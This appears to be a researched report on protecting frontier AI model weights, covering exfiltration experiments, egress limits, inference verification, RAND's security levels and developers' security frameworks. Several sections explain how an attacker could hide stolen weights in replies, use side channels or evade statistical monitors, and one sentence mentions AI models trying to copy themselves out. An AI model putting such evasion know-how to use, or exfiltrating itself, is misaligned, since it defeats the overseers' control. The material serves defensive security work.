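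On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses to covert distillation that amounted to theft. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology covered by export rules. A listing could make it harder for a company to buy chips, but it would not remove the copied answers from its training data or recall an open-weight model it had already released.

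Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had listed no company for distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it. Zhou describes a narrower response taking shape in Congress and the industry, including bans on government purchases of Chinese models and support for American open-weight ones. A ban on government purchases would reduce a Chinese developer's US sales without affecting what it can learn from American models.

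Reuters reported in November that some Chinese developers had asked China's industry regulator to explain how ordinary use of a foreign model differs from organised collection of its output for training. The regulator did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

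## Experiments on carrying weights out of a data centre

A company can distil Claude from answers that Anthropic chose to send, whereas a thief who wants the weights has to get terabytes of data off a guarded server whose owner may be watching the connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of this kind, so the evidence comes from calculations and experiments on small open-weight models. Researchers mostly assume that the thief has already broken in and can read the files, and ask how long it would take to get them out unnoticed.

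### How long a hidden theft takes

Sending the whole file at full speed would create a burst that is easy to spot, so a careful thief sends data only as fast as the owner will overlook:

time to steal = file size / (compression factor × unnoticed data rate)

Copying 2 terabytes of weights out of a data centre at 100 kilobytes a second takes about 231 days, or about 29 days if the thief first compresses the file eightfold. The size of the weights helps the defender, since a list of passwords could be stolen in seconds at the same rate.

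A server that sells answers has to send text to strangers all day, so its owner can't cut the outgoing connection entirely. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages. That adds up to 3 terabytes of text a day, nearly as much as the 3.6 terabytes of weights in the paper's GPT-4-sized model. A thief who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in this traffic and collect them through ordinary customer accounts.

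An egress limit caps how much data may leave a system in a given time. Anthropic announced one among more than 100 security controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The limit applies to the computing environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic called these controls preliminary and aimed its security measures mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It expects to eventually set the limits low enough that even a thief who had deeply compromised its systems would struggle to get the weights out before being detected. The announcement doesn't state the cap, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic also found that introducing a limit forced it to work out how data leaves its internal systems, which helped it detect intruders.

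A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for customers' answers, but those answers can be made much smaller. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers briefly, then compressed them using a language model's predictions, which reduced the text to about 3% of its original size. The cap could then be 33 times lower and still fit the same number of answers. At that lower cap, the 29-day theft would take more than two and a half years if the cap were the only thing slowing the thief. However, customers would get shorter answers, and their devices would have to run a language model to decompress them.

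The same researchers also tested a method in which the larger model sends only ten bits per answer. Anthropic's small model Haiku drafted an answer and sent ten yes-or-no questions to the larger Opus, which replied to each with one bit. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had failed, Haiku corrected 23% to 72% of its answers on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Much of the gain seems to come from letting Haiku reason for longer. On the AIME mathematics problems, it corrected 10.8% when it answered its own questions and 6.9% when Opus answered them.

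### How far the weights can be compressed

Developers who quantize a model want it to run quickly from the smaller files. According to Brown and colleagues, they can usually compress it up to fourfold with little loss while meeting that requirement. A thief can accept a model that works badly at first and repair it later with more training. To see how much smaller the files could then be, Brown and colleagues compressed two of Alibaba's Qwen2 models and retrained them. The table shows the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%.

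| Model | Original score | Bits per weight | Compression from 16 bits | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | 56.5 | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 70.5 | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost 1.6 points at 14-fold compression, which the paper describes as 16-fold. Its retraining used 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. A model with random weights scored 25.6 after the same retraining, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

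The MMLU score understates the damage. At 14-fold compression, the smaller model's prediction error on ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability. The larger model lost 22 MMLU points at 11-fold compression, but it was retrained on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller model, and more might have helped.

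Brown and colleagues expect bigger models to compress better, and suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for Meta's Llama-3-70B. They base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not fully test whether the model still worked. The evidence for compression beyond tenfold with little loss therefore comes from a single model, roughly a thousandth the size of today's largest. Many developers already store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, and a thief who compressed a 4-bit file to 1.15 bits per weight would shrink it only three and a half times.

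### Theft times for text, images and video

Brown and colleagues estimated how long a theft would take, assuming a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights. They also assumed that the thief has 200,000 customer accounts and can use a tenth of the data those accounts receive. The table shows the times their formula gives for four kinds of service, with and without 32-fold compression.

| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
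|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Neither Qwen model was compressed as much as 32-fold in the experiments. With 14-fold compression, stealing the weights through text alone would take about 430 days. By then, free open-weight models would probably have overtaken the stolen model, so a thief who wanted to sell its answers would have nothing to gain.

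The service's output affects how long the theft takes even more than compression does, since adding one image a day cuts the time about fiftyfold. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model's weights on separate machines from those that send images, voice and video to customers, and limiting the data that passes between the two groups. The machines with the weights would then need to send out little more than text.

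A slow theft also gives the owner more chances to notice. If the owner has a probability p of detecting the thief each day, the thief's chance of completing a T-day theft undetected is (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues assume a p of 0.1%, which gives the 188-day theft an 83% chance of success. If p were 1%, the chance would fall to 15%. They acknowledge that the true value depends heavily on circumstances, and that their model ignores how greater activity might make the thief easier to detect. For example, someone running 200,000 accounts is presumably easier to notice than someone running 200.

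### Altering the weights as a defence

Compression works by finding patterns, so Brown and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to have less correlated weights. After 100 million tokens of this training, the model was only 3% to 10% harder to compress. If that means a compressed file 3% to 10% larger, a 29-day theft would take 30 to 32 days.

A developer can also keep changing the weights without changing what the model does. If a program multiplies two numbers, doubling one and halving the other leaves the product the same. Matrices allow many more changes of this kind. If the server makes a new change every few minutes, pieces stolen at different times should no longer fit together. But Brown and colleagues found that a thief could convert the pieces back to a common form. In a test on one layer, recovering useful weights took only tens of training steps. Recovering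 every layer at once was much harder, so the method may still hinder a thief, but Brown and colleagues concluded that it isn't enough by itself.

The researchers thought forensic watermarks were the most promising of the three defences. The developer slightly changes selected weights in each copy to encode when and where that copy was made. If each data centre's copy carries a different mark, the developer can tell which data centre a recovered file came from. Adding a 128-bit mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on an A100 accelerator, and they could still read the whole mark after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens.

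They did not test whether the watermark survives deliberate attempts to remove it. The fine-tuning also used far fewer tokens than the billion they had used to repair a compressed model. The owner needs the stolen weights to read the watermark, but a thief can keep them on his own machines and sell only the model's answers. The watermark would be most useful if the files appeared in public or investigators seized them.

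### Checking answers by computing them again

An owner can also check a model's replies for stolen data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, assume an attacker who fully controls the server running the model and can alter every reply. An accomplice outside sends requests and reads the replies. Because the replies look like normal text, filters that search for strange-looking messages would probably miss the stolen data.

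The defence relies on the way a server chooses each token, using a random number to pick from the model's probabilities. In the earlier tea example, the teacher's probabilities were 0.70 for "cup", 0.25 for "mug" and 0.05 for "bucket". In one common method, a random number below 0.70 selects "cup", one between 0.70 and 0.95 selects "mug", and a higher one selects "bucket". If the number was 0.40, an uncompromised server should have written "cup", so "mug" would need an explanation.

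The server generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce them. In the proposed system, a separate machine logs every request, reply and seed. A verification server then picks some replies at random and recalculates them with a trusted copy of the model. It can check every token of a finished reply in one pass, which is several times more efficient than generating the reply. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

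Honest servers don't always produce identical output, because chips round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can vary with how busy the server is. If the random number in the tea example were 0.6999, a tiny difference in the probabilities could turn "cup" into "mug". Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times. When they arranged the replies as a branching tree, about 95% of the points had only one continuation. For Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, the figure was 99.8%. The verifier therefore estimates how likely it is that rounding alone produced each token, and flags the tokens that rounding can't easily explain.

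An attacker can still hide information in the small variations that the verifier accepts. Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most information these could carry in four open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the maximum was less than 0.5% of what unchecked replies could carry, so a theft would take over 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They expect a real attacker to extract less than this maximum, but their calculation assumes the weights can't be compressed. Eightfold compression would cut 200 days to 25, and the stolen model would still be ahead of the free ones by then.

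The paper is inconsistent about its per-token false-alarm rate. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. If errors on different tokens are independent, about 5% of honest 500-token replies would be flagged at a rate of 0.01%, and more than 99% at a rate of 1%.

### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left open how a security team should combine suspicious tokens from many replies. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest policy, which was to raise an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method classed as dangerous. The alarm went off in nearly every stream of 250 harmless replies, but never for an attacker who controlled the server and did not know the seeds.

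They proposed a test that builds up evidence over many replies. A monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the reply contains a mismatch too large for rounding to explain easily, and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often harmless replies contain such a mismatch, and λ controls how strongly the score reacts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a reply with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. If an honest server produces these mismatches at rate q, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. The full test averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for a large mismatch. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%,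 allowing for errors in estimating q, provided that customers' prompts and the serving software stay similar to those used for the estimate.

In simulations with four models, the test always caught the attacker who didn't know the seeds, typically after 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seeds is harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the test always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 replies, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token. Honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B already produce more large mismatches, which make the attacker's changes harder to spot. A developer would therefore have to calibrate the test separately for each model and server set-up.

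At 0.030 bits per token, sending out a 2-terabyte file compressed eightfold would take about 66 trillion tokens. A 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400, which could fit in a few dozen replies. Verification can therefore make bulk theft of weights impractically slow without protecting short secrets, such as the encryption keys to other copies.

### Insiders, backups and side channels

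Someone inside the data centre could copy the weights to a portable drive without using the customers' connection. A drive that writes 1 gigabyte a second could copy a 2-terabyte file in 33 minutes, and an egress limit would not slow it down. Brown and colleagues exclude insiders with USB drives from their calculations, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude the theft of servers and storage devices.

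Employees also have legitimate ways to move weights. Rinberg and colleagues describe a malicious developer, or someone using a developer's stolen login, who uses valid credentials to send a full set of weights to outside cloud storage. A fine-tuning job might also save its weights where everyone on a shared cluster can read them. A check on the answers sent to customers would miss both. A thief who has already copied an encrypted backup needs only the key. Keeping that key off the servers that answer customers would stop an attacker from sending it out in replies to customers.

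Side channels carry information in something other than the words of a reply. For example, a compromised server could vary the pauses between tokens, which a verifier that compares only the text would not detect. Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding or trimming them to standard lengths, which could make the service slower or less convenient.

Their verifier also fails if the attacker can alter the logs, influence the random numbers or predict which replies it will check. An attacker who broke into the main servers might reach the verification server too. They suggest running several verifiers on isolated machines, each managed by a different team. A verifier does not have to answer customers quickly, so a developer could keep it almost entirely off the network.

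## RAND's five security levels and the controls they require

An egress limit slows a thief who uses a data centre's network connection, but not one who bribes an engineer or walks out with a backup drive. RAND's 2024 study of weight security lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal a model's weights. It divides attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should stop the matching class of attacker and every weaker one.

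### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND's researchers drew on published cases and interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of frontier developers. They included an attack vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if several experts vouched that it had been used in attacks that were still secret, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work.

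| Kind of attack | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw that the owner has not fixed |
| Misusing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | Using a back door in an encryption product |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distilling the model from its answers |
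| Reaching protected data or networks | 3 | Reading the signals that equipment gives off |
| Entering buildings or handling machines | 7 | Planting a portable device |
| Attacking suppliers | 3 | Hiding malicious code in software the developer uses |
| Recruiting or pressuring people | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Some of these attacks are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach at LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix became available.

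Strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. A developer could guard its main copy of the weights perfectly and still have them stolen from a test server where someone left another copy.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack vector against an ordinary technology company. It generally put the defence against a vector in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for amateurs, professional criminals and insiders but higher for states, so the defences against those vectors belong at SL4 or SL5.

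| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
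| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

The ratings apply to a single operation, but a target may face many. If attackers make 50 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. RAND believes the top states can carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, though not all against the same company.

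The independent layers guard against the failure of any one defence. If each layer stops nine attackers in ten and the layers fail independently, one attacker in 100 gets through two layers, one in 10,000 through four, and one in 100 million through eight. But real failures are often connected. If there is a 1% chance that the attacker has recruited an administrator who can switch off every layer, the overall risk stays at about 1% or more however many layers the developer adds. Extra layers therefore help most when different people control them.

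### One weight file under SL3

SL3 is the lowest level that covers insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks for a system at SL2. The measures apply throughout the life of a weight file.

During training, the weights change constantly, and the training software has to read and write them. SL3 requires that any code with access to the weights be simple and use as little outside code as possible. The developer also keeps an inventory of its software and frequently compares its machines with a trusted reference configuration to detect tampering. Researchers lose some freedom to try a new software library the day it comes out, because an attacker could have planted malicious code in it.

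After training, a developer at SL3 stores the weights in a centrally managed system on machines reserved for them. The SL2 measures still apply, so the developer keeps the weights on servers rather than laptops, encrypts them whenever it moves them, and holds the encryption keys in a dedicated system. The developer keeps the data centre guarded or locked at all times, and staff regularly search it for intruders and unauthorised devices.

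Inference requires copies of the weights on the servers that answer customers. SL3 adds automatic detection of malicious requests and limits how often each set of credentials can be used to query the model. These measures make it harder to extract or distil the model through its answers. A limit on each account would be much less useful against the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported, because they spread their requests over thousands of accounts.

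Employees should reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. A researcher, for example, can send a model prompts without being able to download its files. More sensitive actions need approval from several people. The developer monitors how staff use the weights, tells them so, and runs a programme to detect insider threats. It also places honeypots, which are decoys that honest employees have no reason to touch.

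The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to perhaps the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. If each authorised person had a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or letting someone else use their access, the chance of at least one such failure in a year would be 2% with 20 people and 63% with 1,000. RAND suggests, as a compromise, giving many people limited access through software and letting only a few handle the files directly.

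After a developer retires a model, copies may remain on backup drives, in test systems and on disks removed from servers. RAND's overview of its 2024 security levels mentions careful disposal only for printed documents, but the requirement to track every copy applies to these copies too. A developer that encrypts all its copies can also make them unreadable, wherever they are, by destroying the keys.

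### From a list of measures to 262 controls

RAND offered its 2024 lists as guidance for security teams, not as a compliance standard. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which RAND published on 25 August 2026, is more specific. It proposes 262 controls adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many organisations already use the catalogue, so a developer can build on existing procedures and auditors will recognise the terms.

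A control in the catalogue is a short requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. The control on dual authorisation, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions but leaves the organisation to decide which. A developer protecting weights might require two approvals to export a model or change who can read it.

The 262 controls cover 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months, or about five to ten a week, although a large developer would presumably have many in place already. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only about four months, so a developer that began this work when it released a model might replace that model before finishing. SL3 therefore makes more sense as an investment in the buildings, systems and staff that will protect a series of models.

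### What SL5 requires years in advance

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of a standard for the highest level, SL5. Its contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The web edition, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), was updated on 4 June. It has 43 controls in 10 families and also builds on the NIST catalogue. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

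Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to stop a state operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who may spend years and up to $1 billion on one target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) limits its first version to measures that take years to prepare, because a developer can't add them quickly once it needs them.

The standard's building requirements follow American government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier that blocks sound and radio signals, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from following them in. Racks that hold the protected models need extra shielding that reduces electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original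 power. Adding these features to a finished data centre would mean rebuilding much of it.

Suitable chips also take years to develop. The standard requires accelerators that can prove their identity, encrypt data sent between them and keep the weights hidden from the host computer. Chip companies have to design these features into the silicon, so a developer that requests them after the design is finished has to wait for the next generation of chips.

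The third long task is building a trusted workforce. The standard divides jobs into five levels of sensitivity and requires background checks for all of them, using a questionnaire modelled on the one the American government uses for security clearances. Employers repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private companies cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government, and they leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

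They also don't know whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has altered to sabotage a model, or whether an encrypted link between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state. Later versions will show how the standard relates to the US Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information, and will probably deal more directly with AI models that try to copy themselves out. The first version also omits most of the ordinary controls from existing high-security standards, although a developer would need them for SL5.

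### Whether anyone can protect a model in daily use

RAND's experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. A few thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that ordinary commercial products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

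Pessimists can cite RAND's list of successful attacks on several American intelligence agencies and on Iran's nuclear programme, all of which had invested heavily in security. A state can also reuse its tools against many targets, so each further attack takes relatively few additional resources. Sophisticated intruders often go undetected in a system for years, so the lack of a confirmed theft of frontier weights is weak evidence that nobody has stolen any.

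The SL5 standard puts the weights in enclaves, isolated groups of machines inside a network with no outside connections. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and the limit should hold even if an attacker defeats the software. The case for this defence relies on weights being large and on most users of a model never needing to read them.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) claims that developers could build SL5 facilities for running models today, using proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that critical components behave as intended. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the combination of components is still untested.

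These facilities would also have limited connectivity, fixed software and very little physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. This restriction makes the claim easier to reconcile with *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, in which Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states.

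Much of the dispute therefore depends on what "daily use" means. A model that answers requests from a few government offices, on software that never changes, needs far fewer connections than one that serves millions of customers. Researchers developing a model need frequent access to it and keep changing the software around it. SL5 seems most plausible for the government offices and least plausible for the public service, for which RAND said in 2024 that more research was needed. Even if achieved, SL5 is meant to stop most top-priority operations, not all of them.

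### The cost to research and who would pay

SL5 would slow down the people who build models. Programmers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because they would have to test and digitally sign all code before it went in. Researchers and AI systems could try out less thoroughly reviewed code elsewhere on the isolated network, without direct access to the weights. Under RAND's version of SL5, engineers also could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

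Training across several sites would be especially difficult. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and anything above its data limit has to leave on encrypted drives that someone carries. Cursor, for example, sent a few gigabytes of updates to its other sites after each training step of Composer 2. Updates like these would have to travel by courier if they exceeded the limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates this way once a day, but they call the idea speculative and acknowledge that such training may be infeasible.

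Isolation also costs revenue, because a model with no outside connections can't serve most paying customers. A developer could isolate its strongest model and sell a weaker one, but competitors selling their strongest models would have an advantage. Thiergart and colleagues expect this cost to fall as frontier models become more valuable for automating a developer's own research than for serving customers. If they are right, developers will find SL5 easier to accept at the same time as states become more eager to steal the weights.

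*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies will not pay for SL5 on their own, because each extra layer of protection costs more than the last while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. If a state stole a model and used it to attack hospitals, the developer would bear only a small part of the harm. Nevo adds that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't.

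Both want the American government to help. It can investigate foreign spies and warn companies about them to an extent that no private firm can. Nevo proposes starting with small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them. The government would then work with private partners to build full-scale data centres, which it would own, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He recommends developing the ability to reach SL5 without requiring anyone to use it yet, so that the preparation need not slow research. Government ownership would bring better vetting and counterintelligence, but it would not guarantee security, since American intelligence agencies have themselves been breached.

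### Methods that leak without the weights

A rival can also catch up by learning how a developer trains its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in July, extends the five levels to this knowledge. It defines algorithmic insights as techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, such as a better way to select training data or a cheaper way to run a finished model.

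Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better methods, roughly a threefold improvement each year. A rival that obtained a year's worth of these methods could do with $100 million of computing power what would otherwise cost $300 million.

Methods are harder to guard than weights because they take up so little space. At 100 kilobytes a second, stealing 2 terabytes of weights takes months, but stealing a 5-kilobyte description of a training method would take a twentieth of a second. Experts at a workshop for the study warned that even an idea as important as attention, the central mechanism in today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Copies of an insight may also exist in code, documents and chat messages, and researchers take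 their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 44 attack vectors and five levels of insight security. Their main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know a complete method and each person sees only what their work requires. The first two levels mostly involve good ordinary security. The third adds formal classification of information, separate networks and a programme against insider threats. The top two may require isolated offices and restrictions on travel and communication.

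Restricting access to a developer's methods could harm research more than protecting its weights does. People can use a model through an interface without access to the weight file, but researchers often improve a method by discussing it with colleagues who work on something else. A developer might therefore choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its methods, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. It still has to protect the weights, because a thief who has them can work out some of the methods used to make them.

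Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, whereas stolen methods are useful only to someone with enough chips, data and skilled staff to apply them. For a well-equipped rival, the methods may be worth more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. A company that had learned this technique before its inventors published it could have used it to improve every language model it trained afterwards.

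## How frontier developers guard their weights

RAND can recommend controls, but each developer chooses which attackers to defend against. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a voluntary framework that calls for stronger protection of more dangerous models. Anthropic gives the most detail about which attackers it expects to stop, and it explicitly excludes state spies who target it and employees with access to its weights.

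### Attackers in and out of scope

Anthropic guards its strongest models to a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic describes the standard as protection against most non-state attackers, such as cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The standard does not cover attacks by states that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders".

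A footnote defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on the access a person's job gives them more than on skill, so ASL-3 should stop a resentful employee in another department but not an engineer who runs the servers. RAND puts disgruntled employees among the attackers that SL3 should stop.

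Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) was a more likely route to one than theft. It also thought that so few employees could steal the weights that they added little to the risk. But a single employee who posted the files online would give everyone an unguarded model, and Anthropic couldn't fix that the way it can patch a jailbreak.

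The February report lists ten controls, most of which would apply if an attacker tricked an engineer into typing a password into a fake login page. The password alone would not work, because the engineer also needs a physical security key that responds only to the real site. If the attacker stole a logged-in session, Anthropic's systems would reject requests from outside approved network locations, and users of privileged accounts have to log in again every hour. Systems that hold weights accept only approved company devices, and employees' devices run only approved software. Reading the weights requires a second employee's approval. Cloud rules block anyone from writing the weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, and a limit on outbound data slows any large transfer. Anthropic also separates its networks and searches its logs for unusual activity.

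An insider with legitimate access already has the key, the device and the right network, so the main obstacles are the second approver, the storage rules, the egress limit and the monitoring. Outsiders cannot judge how well these work. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in its next report and did not identify which six. Publishing the gaps would help attackers, but hiding them leaves customers and governments to take the company's word.

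Some critics doubt that Anthropic meets even its narrower promise. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, notes that the corporate spies Anthropic promised to stop would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Such a theft seems unlikely because a cloud company caught stealing from a customer could lose much of its business, but that incentive is a reason to trust the company, not a security control.

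Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs strong safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The security measures include giving staff only the access their work requires, layered defences and regular audits by outside firms. In 2026 OpenAI set stricter security requirements for GPT-6 Astra.

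Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

### Anthropic's separate standards for itself and the industry

In the May 2025 edition of its policy, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The edition that took effect on 8 July separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

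| What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Protection at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
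| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research, and central records of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus limits on every insider, including the chief executive |

Anthropic says it can't commit to the last column unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused to improve its security while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The argument applies fairly well to weight theft, because a thief can pick the easiest target. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and a state has a 2% chance of stealing the first and a 30% chance of stealing the second. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that it steals at least one model is 1 − 0.98 × 0.70, or 31.4%. Making the first developer's weights impossible to steal would lower that chance only to 30%.

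The argument is much weaker if the first developer's model is far ahead, because the second model is then a poor substitute. Anthropic accepts this. It promises to delay development and deployment if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level have strong protections and it has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, although Anthropic remains free to pause.

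### The security work of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. It judged that its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its exposure was growing faster than its security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and pausing most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had by early summer.

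The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, which leaves attackers fewer logins to steal. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic that isn't specifically allowed. But an engineer who can request temporary access is still a sophisticated insider under Anthropic's definition, and therefore outside the scope of ASL-3.

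Longer-term work has moved more slowly. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals and target dates, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could focus on more immediate improvements. It also wrote that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The draft SL5 standard relies on such networks.

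Anthropic aims to complete a broad upgrade of its internal security by 1 July 2027. It also considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, Anthropic could have such a model, for which it recommends roughly SL4 security, several months before the upgrade is due.

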